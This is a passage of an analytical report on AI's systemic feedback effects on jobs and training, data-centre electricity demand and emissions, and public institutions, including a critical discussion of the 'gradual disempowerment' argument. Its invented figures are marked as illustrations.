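This loop is balancing because it has one negative link. But the last link could also be negative, since a firm with falling sales may automate to cut costs, and the loop would then be reinforcing. Lower pay would also reduce tax revenue.

There is almost no evidence so far that this loop operates, because AI has not visibly reduced total wage income. Suppose young workers in exposed jobs would normally earn 2% of a country's wages (an invented figure). Even if their employment were 19% lower and nobody else earned more, total wages would fall by only about 0.4%. Georgieva sees no apparent impact on the overall job market yet, although employers' demand for workers in highly exposed occupations has declined by about 10% in Asia and the Pacific.

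Whether demand would fall in a more automated economy depends on who owns the machines. Korinek and Suh's basic model has a single representative household that owns all the capital, so it gains more from its machines than it loses in wages. In reality, many people own little besides their ability to work. The Bank for International Settlements' model, in which only one class of household owns capital, is better suited to studying the feedback between automation and demand.

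### Fewer beginners and fewer people able to check AI

There is more evidence for the training loop. Junior hiring has fallen, and people gain experience mainly through junior jobs. Klein Teeselink warns that firms without junior roles may struggle to develop senior staff.

In the payroll data, employment has risen among experienced workers in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and not from textbooks. Worryingly, firms seem to want more of this knowledge while hiring fewer of the young people who would later acquire it.

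The loss would build up slowly. In an invented example, a profession has 100,000 members with forty-year careers and normally takes on 2,500 trainees a year. If it took on a fifth fewer, it would be short of 5,000 people after ten years, or 5% of its normal size. Most professions could cope with that. If firms halved their intake, the shortage would be 12,500 people, all of whom would have had up to ten years' experience.

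Whether AI or remote work caused the fall in hiring, there will be fewer experienced people to check AI's work, so the cause matters less for this loop than for the remedy. Lambert and Schindler are fairly optimistic because they think better management can solve the problems of training people remotely, whereas a fall caused by AI would need more drastic policies.

There is less evidence on whether the people who remain would check AI well. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. The experiment shows that having a person in the process doesn't guarantee a proper check, but it didn't test whether people with less training do worse.

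*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong when AI agents help with or take over 2,078 job tasks. Of the scenarios, 21.3% involved workers losing skills, including the ability to oversee AI. In most of these, AI assisted a worker rather than took over the task, so keeping people in their jobs may not be enough to preserve their skills. Workers who reviewed a sample of the scenarios found them plausible, but this does not show how often they happen.

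Several things could weaken the loop. Experiments suggest that chatbots help less experienced workers most, so trainees, though fewer, might learn faster. The new checking tasks in Denmark could also serve as training. If automated checks became reliable enough, a shortage of human checkers would matter less, although someone would still have to confirm that the automated checks worked.

### Competition to automate

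Suppose every accounting firm spends €95 on an audit and charges €100. One firm adopts AI, cuts its cost to €80 and charges €90. Its rivals have to adopt AI too or lose clients. Once they all have, competition may push the price down to €85. Each firm again earns €5 per audit, but none can afford to go back. (The figures are invented.)

This loop reinforces itself if the firms' spending helps AI developers build cheaper and better models, which puts more pressure on the firms that still rely on people. It can also affect how carefully firms use AI. A firm that has a senior auditor review every AI-written report may have to drop the review if its rivals don't pay for one.

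Bengio and colleagues expect that competitive pressure to automate could grow as AI becomes cheaper. The rapid rise in adoption is consistent with this, but people may also be adopting AI simply because they find it useful. In Denmark, about 40% of workers whose employers neither encouraged chatbot use nor provided tools or training had still used chatbots at work. A better test of competitive pressure would be whether firms adopt AI sooner after a close competitor does, but the employment studies described here do not examine that.

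Competition destroys jobs, but it also forces firms to pass their savings on to customers, which raises sales and, if demand is elastic enough, employment. Lower wages could also slow automation by making people cheaper to employ than AI for some tasks. This effect has been weak so far. Advertised salaries have fallen in exposed British occupations, but the American payroll data show little change in base pay, even for the young workers whom firms are hiring less.

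## Energy: rising demand, efficiency gains and limits on computing power

A shortage of electricity limits how much computing AI developers can add. This feedback can affect AI within a few years, much sooner than a shortage of experienced auditors would. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, measures data centres' electricity use and projects it years ahead. AI safety assessments mostly treat energy as a sign of how fast AI could improve, and contain much less about how AI's electricity demand affects grids and the climate.

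### From a prompt to the power grid

The main chain runs as follows:

AI use → (+) computation → (+) electricity demand → (+) investment in grids and power plants → (?) electricity prices

More electricity demand also means more emissions, by an amount that depends on the fuel.

A 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy spent developing the model, according to the research group Epoch AI's guide *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). An average American household uses about 29,000 watt-hours a day, so it would have to send more than 400 such messages a day to raise its energy use by 1%.

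AI agents use far more, because they read longer inputs and do more computing before they finish. Video generation, reasoning and agents' tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Suppose an audit agent needs a thousand times as much as the chatbot message, or 600 watt-hours. An accounting firm that ran it 100 times a day would use about as much electricity as two households. (The example is invented.)

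Developing a model takes energy too. Training the final version of xAI's Grok 4 used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. Final training runs are a small part of development. Ostrovsky shows that they accounted for less than a quarter of spending on computing for research and development at OpenAI and two other developers.

### Data-centre demand and AI's share of it

The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that this was 17% more than in 2024, while total global electricity demand grew by 3%. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts world consumption at 28,600 TWh. Dividing the two totals gives data centres a share of about 1.7%, though the IEA puts it at 1.5%.

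The IEA projected that data centres would use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, or around 3% of world demand. In November 2026, its annual *World Energy Outlook* put the figure at about 1,000 TWh, as reported in Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026). That projection is from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

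AI's share is harder to pin down. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030. Two rough calculations give a range:

- **Upper figure:** all data centres together used about 415 TWh in 2024, according to Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*, so the total rose by 70 TWh in 2025. If AI-focused sites caused the whole rise, they went from 140 to 210 TWh, which is 43% of the total. The share could be higher only if other data centres used less than before.
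- **Lower figure:** in January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts (GW), according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Running 10 GW for a whole year takes 88 TWh, or 18% of the total.

By mid-2026, AI computing was drawing tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak demand, by Ostrovsky's account.

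Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) emphasises that global shares obscure how concentrated the demand is. In the United States, AI accounts for a few per cent of annual electricity consumption, less than air conditioning at 12%, according to Ostrovsky. But American electricity use is growing again. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts a rise of close to 2% a year to 2030, more than twice the rate of the past decade. The IEA expects data centres to cause almost half of the growth.

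Epoch AI tracks the hardware. The computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. At the largest single sites, the record for power capacity doubles every 10 months and the record for computing capacity every seven, as Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports. Converting both to yearly rates shows how fast efficiency is improving at these sites:

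computing: 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 times a year

power: 2^(12/10) ≈ 2.3 times a year

computing per unit of power: 3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.4 times a year

Each year, the largest data centres get about 40% more computing from each unit of power, but their power capacity still more than doubles.

### How earlier projections have fared

The IEA's projection of electricity use by all data centres has held up well so far. In 2025, the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projected 945 TWh in 2030, with growth of about 15% a year from 2024. Actual growth in the first year was 17%, and the IEA has since changed its 2030 estimate by only about 55 TWh.

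AI's part of the total grew faster than that. The IEA had projected that electricity use by accelerated servers, the specialised machines that mostly run AI, would grow by an average of 30% a year over six years. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. The two categories overlap but are not the same, and one year's growth is a weak test of a six-year projection.

Other estimates were much too high. Brookings cites one in which data centres use nearly 1,050 TWh of electricity by 2026. If their use grows by another 17% this year, it will reach about 570 TWh, a little over half that. Some of the gap may arise because some totals include cryptocurrency mining.

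Lists of planned projects are also a poor guide to demand. In some major markets, planned data centres would need more power than the area's current peak demand if companies built them all, according to 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026). The IEA expects some will never be built, and says companies often request larger grid connections than their data centres need at first.

### Prices and emissions

New data centres can push electricity prices up or down. Take a utility with fixed costs of €100 million a year that sells 1 TWh. It has to recover €100 per megawatt-hour. If a data centre buys another 0.25 TWh and the existing lines can carry it, the fixed cost falls to €80. But if the utility has to spend an extra €50 million a year on new lines and plants, the cost rises to €120, unless the data centre pays for them. (The figures are invented.)

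In the United States, growing electricity demand has been linked to both lower and higher prices. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that linked growth in demand to lower average retail prices at state level. Virginia and other states with many data centres often had smaller price rises than the national average between 2020 and 2025. In early 2026, however, wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher than a year before, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of that increase, or 19 percentage points, to data centres.

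Some observers blame the regional grid operator's flawed demand forecasts for that increase. Texas, whose pricing relies less on forecasts, had a much smaller rise despite significant demand from data centres. If these observers are right, overestimating AI's growth can raise household bills before the new data centres start running.

Data centres cause less than 1% of global CO₂ emissions, according to a 2025 IEA report that Ostrovsky cites. The agency now expects their emissions to rise by 70% by 2030 while their electricity use roughly doubles, so emissions per unit of electricity would fall by about 15% (1.7 ÷ 2 = 0.85). Energy sources differ greatly by region. According to Kitson, by 2030 natural gas will supply around 60% of American data centres' electricity, coal will supply almost half of the electricity for Chinese AI data centres, and renewables will meet around 70% of demand in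 the EU.

Local pollution can be serious even where the global share is small. In Memphis, Tennessee, xAI installed gas turbines to run the data centre that trained Grok 4. According to Ostrovsky, researchers found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory diseases, then spiked in nearby neighbourhoods.

### Scarce power as a brake

In the balancing loop between data centres and electricity prices, the link from price back to construction is weak for AI. Energy costs little compared with chips, so a company willing to pay for the chips will probably pay for the power too, as Ostrovsky argues. Waiting times are a stronger brake:

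new data centres → (+) requests for grid connections → (+) waiting times → (−) new data centres

The IEA considers very fast growth in the next few years less likely because of bottlenecks, of which power is only one. A shortage of memory for AI chips will probably last until at least the end of 2027. The slower growth in new computing since 2023 is therefore not good evidence that electricity is the main limit, especially because Epoch AI describes 2023 as an unusual surge after the release of ChatGPT.

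Some companies avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. But the IEA calculates that a reliable on-site gas supply needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre's demand. Turbine orders also rose by 70% in 2025, so companies that choose this option may have to wait for turbines instead.

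Over a longer period, the same demand can set off a reinforcing loop:

computing → (+) power demand → (+) investment in power supply → (+) power capacity → (+) computing

Turbine factories and transmission lines take years to build, so energy limits slow the growth of AI computing at first, and growth accelerates later. The IEA's outlook similarly describes bottlenecks in the near term and a possible surge after 2030, once investment has relieved them. A developer that based its forecast of AI computing growth only on the next three years could badly underestimate growth in the following decade.

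Flexible data centres could ease the shortage sooner. According to Ostrovsky, the American grid could free 76 GW of capacity if data centres cut their annual energy use by 0.25%, or about 22 hours' worth, when other demand peaks. That is about three-quarters of the 100 GW that American AI data centres might need by 2030. However, training requires a high and sustained power supply, which makes such flexibility difficult.

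Public opposition also slows the growth of computing power. The IEA reports that communities are resisting data centres because of electricity prices and the environment, and that surveys show growing concern about AI's effect on jobs. The labour market and the power supply could be part of one feedback loop, in which job losses from AI turn voters against data centres, councils refuse permits and computing power grows more slowly.

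### The rebound effect

The IEA estimates that energy use per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years. Total use keeps rising, however. The rebound effect may explain part of this, because people use more computing when it gets cheaper.

The elasticity relation for audits and accountants also works for computation and energy. Suppose the energy per computation halves, and the price of computation halves with it. If η is the price elasticity of demand, the amount of computation grows by a factor of 2^η, and each computation needs half as much energy:

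change in energy use = 2^η ÷ 2 = 2^(η−1)

| η | Computation | Energy use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +41% | −29% |
| 1 | +100% | No change |
| 1.3 | +146% | +23% |

With no rebound, energy use would fall by 50%. At η = 0.5, extra use cancels about two-fifths of that saving. At η = 1.3, extra use exceeds the saving, so total energy use rises.

The relation assumes that η is constant, that only the price changes, that suppliers can meet any demand, and that the price of computing falls by the same percentage as the energy used per computation. The last assumption is the least realistic, because electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. If electricity made up 10% of that cost (an invented figure), halving the energy per computation would lower the price by only 5%. At η = 1.3, computation would then rise by about 7% and energy use would fall by about 47%, so saving electricity alone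 causes little rebound.

But new chips and better software also reduce the hardware each task needs, which lowers the price far more. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level.

If a data centre has a fixed grid connection and customers waiting, its owner will use all the power that more efficient chips save. Halving the energy per computation then doubles the amount of computing and leaves electricity use unchanged, whatever the value of η. Efficiency gains therefore make scarce power less of a limit on AI.

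There seems to be no measured price elasticity for AI use. Growth figures allow only a crude calculation. Major providers reported that their revenue had risen fivefold in a year, according to the IEA. If prices fell ninefold, the low end of Epoch AI's range, customers must have bought 45 times as much. Attributing all of that to price gives:

η = ln 45 ÷ ln 9 ≈ 1.7

This is almost certainly too high. The number of users tripled over the same period, and many probably came because the models had improved. Customers also moved to newer and larger models, whose prices did not fall ninefold. Ostrovsky concludes that growth in model size, which isn't purely a response to price, has outweighed the efficiency savings. A developer could get a much better estimate by offering the same model to randomly chosen business customers at different prices and recording how much they use it.

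### Energy as an input and energy as a harm

Bengio and colleagues treat energy mainly as a possible limit on AI progress, and the EU's Code of Practice has a similar emphasis. The Code lists forecasts of energy use, alongside forecasts of computing, data and algorithmic efficiency, as background information that developers may gather when they analyse a risk. Forecasts of energy use could help estimate how soon someone could train a model that can attack a power grid.

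A developer can drop the environment from its list of systemic risks by arguing that electricity use depends on hardware and the number of users, not on high-impact capabilities. This argument has become weaker because, as the IEA points out, new capabilities make far more energy-intensive uses possible. For example, people began running day-long audit agents only once models could do the work.

For a safety assessor, it makes sense to ask first how much computing the power supply will allow. The answer still depends on the harm that AI's demand causes. Suppose an assessor expects 10 GW of new data centres in a region by 2029. If the first 4 GW push up household bills and the government stops issuing permits, the other 6 GW will not arrive, and the forecast of AI progress will be wrong. (The figures are invented.)

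The AI Act deals with energy separately from systemic risk. Article 53 and Annex XI require providers of general-purpose models to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption and give this documentation to the AI Office on request. They don't require providers to judge whether that consumption is acceptable. A provider that doesn't know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources used. The duty also covers models below the systemic-risk level, with an exemption for some open-source ones.

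The Code's transparency chapter asks for the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours. For everyday use it asks only how much computation the model needs for a standard task. The total would require two more figures, the energy per computation and the number of tasks:

energy in use = computation per task × energy per computation × number of tasks

### The December 2025 expert assessment

*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers more than data centres' own use of energy and water. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker wrote the assessment at the German Informatics Society, with funding from Germany's research ministry. They define systemic environmental risks as harms that arise mainly from AI's integration into society and infrastructure and spread through feedbacks.

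They reviewed academic and other literature and interviewed six experts, two for each of three case studies: agriculture and biodiversity, oil and gas, and waste management. From this they built a framework with three levels:

- **Structural conditions:** a few powerful companies, limited governance, market pressure and a lack of transparency.
- **Amplifying mechanisms:** rebound effects and path dependencies, among others. A path dependency arises when earlier choices make it costly to change course. For example, a city that designs its recycling plants around one AI system may be stuck with it.
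- **Impacts:** depleted resources, toxic pollution, the loss of local and Indigenous knowledge, and ecosystems and communities that recover less easily from shocks.

Schön and colleagues found that the environmental harm falls disproportionately on marginalised communities, while the benefits go to a few well-resourced actors. They also report company data showing that Google's emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, although it had improved efficiency and bought more renewable power.

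Their main recommendation goes much further than the AI Act. Developers would have to complete standardised assessments of life-cycle and systemic risks before releasing a model, and weigh its social benefits against its environmental harms. Independent checks would replace self-reporting.

The assessment gives no probabilities and doesn't estimate how strong any of the feedbacks are. Schön and colleagues did not follow a systematic review protocol, one author selected the sources, and they used the interviews only as illustrations. They acknowledge that the focus on risk may make their work look pessimistic about technology. The assessment is useful as a list of mechanisms to look for, but a regulator could not use it to decide whether a particular model's environmental risk is acceptable.

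### Could AI save more energy than it uses?

The strongest reason to expect a net benefit is that AI can reduce waste in much larger industries. Well-documented uses, such as better control of factories and power grids, could save over 13 exajoules a year by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption, according to the IEA. The 950 TWh it projects for data centres in 2030 equals about 3.4 exajoules, so the potential saving is nearly four times as large. (The comparison is rough, because the years differ and power stations burn more energy than they deliver.)

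The saving of 13 exajoules depends on removing barriers to adoption. Energy companies told the IEA that the largest barrier was a lack of digital skills. The IEA also estimates that AI-driven economic growth could raise global energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, which might cancel the saving. AI can also make oil and gas cheaper to find.

Even if the savings occur, frontier developers could claim only some of them. Many would come from older kinds of machine learning that manage heating or power systems, as Ostrovsky notes, although frontier models may help by speeding up scientific discovery. A developer assessing a new model should count only the savings that would not happen without it. For example, if a factory's existing software already cuts its gas use by 5%, the developer of a new chatbot should not count that reduction.

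## Public institutions: workload, revenue and the capacity to govern

Courts, tax offices and regulators have to deal with many of AI's effects on jobs and security, and some of them also have to control AI. AI could make this harder by giving officials more work, shifting income away from the wages that governments tax, making officials dependent on systems they can't inspect, and giving AI companies more influence over their regulators. But public bodies can use AI too, and it may make them better at their jobs.

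### More complaints than officials can read

A chatbot can draft a legal complaint in a minute, but someone at the court or agency still has to read it. Suppose a consumer regulator gets 1,000 complaints a month and has enough staff to handle 1,100. If AI raises the number to 1,500, the backlog grows by 400 a month, and after a year the regulator is more than four months behind. (The figures are invented.)

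The oversight of AI suffers if the same officials are responsible for both. The EU's AI Office, for example, takes complaints from the public and also assesses developers' reports. This could create a loop:

time for AI oversight → (−) harmful uses of AI → (+) complaints → (+) backlog → (−) time for AI oversight

With two negative links, the loop reinforces itself.

Some of the extra complaints are worth having, because they come from people with a good case who could never afford a lawyer. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives bans on AI legal advice as an example of protecting the status quo at the expense of progress. The regulator can also use AI. If this lets its staff handle 40% more complaints, they can deal with 1,540 a month and the backlog stops growing.

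Britain's AISI reports that AI tools are already overwhelming teachers, but it gives no figures. Computer security is a better-documented case of AI creating work faster than people can safely do it.

### Software patches and the November 2026 outages

In October 2026, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, and organisations hurried to install updates. On 17 November, an internal network that the US National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified information went down. The NSA said this happened "during scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up", and that this had happened at the NSA (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). The accounts are compatible,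 since installing patches can be routine maintenance, but only Clayton's connects the outage to AI.

A patch to one program can stop other programs that depend on it from working, so careful organisations first test the patch on a copy of their system. They have less time to test if attackers may exploit the flaw before the patch is installed. Releasing a patch can also help attackers, who study it to find the flaw it fixes. Google reported in November that hackers were using language models to do this. Justin Cappos, a security professor at New York University, said AI was not quite as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them.

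A simple calculation shows how quickly the risk of an outage can grow:

expected failures = patches installed × probability that a patch causes a failure

Suppose an agency installs 100 patches a month and one in 1,000 brings down an important system. It can expect 0.1 failures a month, or one every ten months. If the number of patches triples and hurried testing doubles the failure rate per patch, it can expect 0.6 failures a month, or about one every seven weeks. These numbers are invented, but the tripling is plausible. *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) reports that Nicole Perlroth, a former New York Times cybersecurity reporter, wrote that AI had pushed the discovery of flaws to three times the previous year's pace.

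Several other large systems failed that month. Microsoft's email and workplace tools went down on 11 November, a fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide for over four hours on 13 November, and JPMorgan Chase and Apple had problems in the following days. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them, and the companies also said there was no evidence of either. Microsoft said AI was not the cause of its failure, which it traced partly to a defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, before the PHP alert.

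Outages that aren't directly linked can still share a cause, such as pressure to patch quickly. McAfee relays a Washington Sun report, based on three anonymous sources, that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that this was the explanation. That is weak evidence, and the PHP alert can't explain a fix that Microsoft started months earlier. Clayton's statement is good evidence only for the NSA outage.

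More failures of this kind are likely. Clayton told Americans to expect them as companies and agencies modernise ageing systems (Slashdot, *US Intelligence Chief Predicts More Tech Outages As Systems Undergo Upgrades*, 2026). Former security officials also warned that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase downtime (DiMolfetta, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, 2026). Leaving the flaws unfixed would be little safer, because attackers can also use AI to find them.

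The NSA case is only part of a feedback loop. AI's ability to find flaws led to urgent patching, which disrupted a government agency. The disruption would complete the loop if it then changed how the government controls AI, for example by drawing engineers away from testing AI models to repair government networks. Grantham-Philips and colleagues do not report such a change.

### Tax revenue when wages shrink

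Most governments tax work heavily, so a shift of income from workers to the owners of AI could cost them revenue. Suppose an economy produces €1,000 billion a year. Workers receive 60% of it and pay 30% in tax, while owners of capital receive 40% and pay 15%:

revenue = 600 × 0.30 + 400 × 0.15 = €240 billion

The table shows what happens if the tax rates stay the same. (All the figures are invented.)

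| Size of economy | Workers' share | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|
| €1,000 billion | 60% | €240 billion |
| €1,000 billion | 50% | €225 billion |
| €1,067 billion | 50% | €240 billion |
| €10,000 billion | 0% | €1,500 billion |

A moderate shift of income from labour to capital reduces government revenue by about 6%, but economic growth of 7% would make up for it. If AI did all the work and made the economy ten times larger, the government would be far richer.

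A government could become worse at overseeing AI whether it is poorer or richer. A poorer one might lose its model testers to AI companies that pay more. A richer one might get most of its revenue from a few AI companies, which would give its finance ministry a strong reason to object whenever a regulator wanted to withdraw one of their models.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry mainly about governments that grow rich from AI. They compare them to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them. Taxing AI companies more heavily, a common proposal for replacing lost income tax, could therefore make governments more dependent on those companies. Kulveit and colleagues still recommend progressive taxes on AI revenue, partly to pay for human participation in important sectors. They expect measures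 that limit AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps.

There is little sign so far that income is shifting away from workers. Their share of American income has stayed at around 60% for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues, and AI has not visibly reduced total wages.

### Officials who can't check the systems they use

Suppose a consumer regulator clears its backlog by having AI propose a decision on every complaint. After ten years, few of its officials will have ever decided a complaint without AI, and they may not notice the AI's mistakes. This matters most for complaints about AI products, especially if the regulator bought its AI from the company it is investigating.

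Kulveit and colleagues point out that people can question a human official and hold them to account. An AI system's reasoning may be too complex for a person to review without relying on more AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a reinforcing loop in which institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more to AI. Officials then lose the skills to challenge the system's decisions, which makes further delegation look sensible. The argument is theoretical and concerns governments that already have AI able to do everything people can, but a large backlog could give an ordinary agency the same reason to start delegating today.

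The evidence is mostly indirect. According to *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), AI is rapidly becoming part of the core functioning of US critical infrastructure, and adoption is growing faster than the ability to guard against the risks. The clinicians who became worse at detecting tumours without AI show that skills can fade within months, but neither finding is about regulators. AISI says reliable data are lacking on how different sectors use advanced AI and with what effects, which makes it hard to know how far officials already depend on it.

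### AI companies' influence over regulators

Companies that build AI have a financial reason to resist some kinds of regulation. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing both government policy and public attitudes. For AI, the loop would be:

AI adoption → (+) developers' profits → (+) spending on political influence → (−) strictness of regulation → (−) AI adoption

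This loop reinforces itself only if strict rules reduce adoption. If they increase adoption by making customers trust AI more, the last link is positive and the loop balances.

Companies can also influence regulators because they know more about their models than anyone else. Governments depend on them for information. Lawmakers have used developers' own frameworks, and the EU relied on a blog post for news of the Hugging Face attack. Neither example shows that companies used this dependence to get weaker rules, and regulators can push back, as the European Commission did with its formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic.

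Governments may protect AI companies without being lobbied if they see the companies as a source of national power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes a "tech-industrial complex" of large technology companies, investors, research organisations and government agencies. According to Jedlička, the current US administration sees this complex as critical to the country's lead in AI and to its military dominance. A regulator that wants to delay a model then has to argue with the defence ministry as well as the developer.

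A good test of companies' influence would compare successive drafts of AI rules with companies' requests and with those of unions, consumer groups and safety organisations. Kulveit and colleagues add that researchers should track AI's role in lobbying. A company that used AI to write thousands of persuasive submissions to a consultation would increase both the regulator's workload and its own influence.

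### Whether institutions serve people because they need them

Kulveit and colleagues combine these problems into a larger argument that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if AI improves only in small steps and no AI system ever seizes power. They call this gradual disempowerment and think it could end in human extinction.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that institutions serve people partly because people can vote, strike and boycott, and partly because institutions depend on them. They argue that states built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Even a dictator needs guards, who may refuse an order. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, suggested in an interview with Wiblin that democracy may be just a brief episode in history.

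However, many states look after pensioners and severely disabled people, who supply little labour. Norway has earned a great deal from oil and is still a democracy. States that badly needed labour have also used slavery and conscription to get it, so being needed doesn't guarantee good treatment.

Kulveit and colleagues say the importance of dependence is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen a society without it, though they don't claim it is the only thing that protects people. That may be true, but it also makes the claim hard to test. Oil states are only a partial test, because oil revenue can replace taxes but not police officers, judges or clerks, while AI might replace all of them. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive at least some loss of dependence. Dependence is plausibly one of several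 things that protect people, but nobody knows how much protection would remain without it.

### Whether AI would end that need

The next step in the argument is that AI will make people less necessary. Firms that keep humans in charge may lose to firms that don't, and states face similar pressure from rival states. AI systems are easy to copy, while people take years to train. Governments may also like AI officials because they never strike, take bribes or build a following of their own.

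Kulveit and colleagues think the process can start before AI is good enough to take over a task. If people expect that it will, they have less reason to learn the task and employers have less reason to teach it. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more necessary, as in the accounting example.

Kapoor and colleagues expect organisations to change much more slowly than AI improves, because regulation, professional norms and habit slow adoption. This gives people time to respond. Their argument is a strong objection to predictions of sudden upheaval, but a weaker one to gradual disempowerment, which doesn't have to happen quickly.

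People who lose their jobs might also keep their money and influence if everyone held shares in AI companies or had an AI system to invest for them. Duvenaud replies that before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. The comparison has limits because the aristocrats lost ground to other people, not to machines. Many people today also own far less than an aristocrat did, so they would need a large redistribution of wealth before ownership could protect them.

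Some AI researchers reply that the problem can wait, because future AI that does what we want will help us solve it. A post by one of the paper's authors, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, questions who "we" would be. A powerful company or government will probably have built such a system, and weaker AI will already have changed that institution's incentives. There is no good reason to assume the system would represent each citizen.

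That answers the researchers who want to wait, but raises a difficulty for the original argument. If a few executives or officials still control the most capable AI, they have taken power from everyone else, but humanity as a whole has not lost it. Competition law and limits on executive power could help against that, but they would be much less useful if the people nominally in charge of a ministry could only approve what its AI systems proposed.

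### Whether the economy, culture and the state can correct each other

If AI weakens people's position in the economy, they might hope to restore it through politics. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such remedies can solve the economic problem but leave people with less political power. For example, if AI replaces most workers and the government pays everyone an income, people depend more on the state, which can threaten to stop their payments. Politicians also have less reason to listen to them, because their taxes no longer fund the state.

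"Gradual Disempowerment" also argues that influence between institutions can do harm as easily as good. A government can regulate companies, but companies can lobby the government and advertise to voters. In a post, co-author Jan Kulveit calls the usual response a "shell game", in which people who hear about a problem in the economy say the state will fix it, and people who hear about a problem in the state say culture will.

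But if influence can flow in either direction, recovery should also be able to spread. Workers who lose income can still vote, and they can demand higher taxes on AI companies while they have the power to get them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that every institution has the same incentives to replace people, so all of them will tend to weaken together. This reply holds only if AI makes people unnecessary almost everywhere. If courts or armies still need humans, those institutions could help to correct the others.

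Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedbacks that make things worse, and so describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight back. How they see the situation can matter as much as the facts, as in a bank run, where customers' fear that a bank will fail makes it fail. Public resistance to data centres is a real example of the balancing feedback that Jedlička thinks is missing.

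Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and stop the process. They answer that companies could use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion, and that police with advanced AI could shut down unrest before it had any effect. The point about police applies to a much later stage. While police forces still consist of people, resistance has a better chance than Kulveit and colleagues allow. Resistance could also be dangerous. Jedlička thinks the most serious disruption may come from people's expectation of very advanced AI, possibly before it exists, and calls this a "social singularity".

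The argument reaches "fed back" on this report's four-step scale because it explains in words how lost influence would make AI harder to control. Kulveit and colleagues don't measure the strength of any of the links, so a risk assessor could use the argument to decide what to look for, but not to estimate the probability of the outcome.

### How institutions could adapt

AI can also set off a balancing loop in public services:

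backlog → (+) officials' use of AI → (−) backlog

Kulveit and colleagues accept that a government run largely by AI could have less crime and low-level corruption, higher tax revenue and more efficient services. The World Health Organization's faster Ebola reports are an early example of such a gain. Oversight would improve as AI did if officials spent the time they saved on inspecting AI companies, but not if the government cut their posts instead.

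Kapoor and colleagues argue that institutions should adapt. They reject the view, which they find among AI executives and some of the industry's critics, that superintelligent AI will overcome every obstacle. They also reject the view that technology must fit existing professions and rules. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to go beyond this observation, where many people stop, and ask which parts of drug testing could safely become faster, such as by replacing some experiments with computer simulations.

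They also want resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, to become central to managing AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so making models safe or restricting access to them can't be the only defence. In the patching case, a resilient agency would install each update on a few machines first, keep the old version ready and have a second network for urgent messages. It would then lose an hour to a bad patch instead of a day. These measures would help whether or not AI was used to find the flaw, and the agency could take them without waiting for AI companies to act.

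Their work also suggests caution about which tasks to hand over to AI. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. A public office might therefore let AI check that a form is complete long before letting it decide whether a family deserves an exception to the rules.

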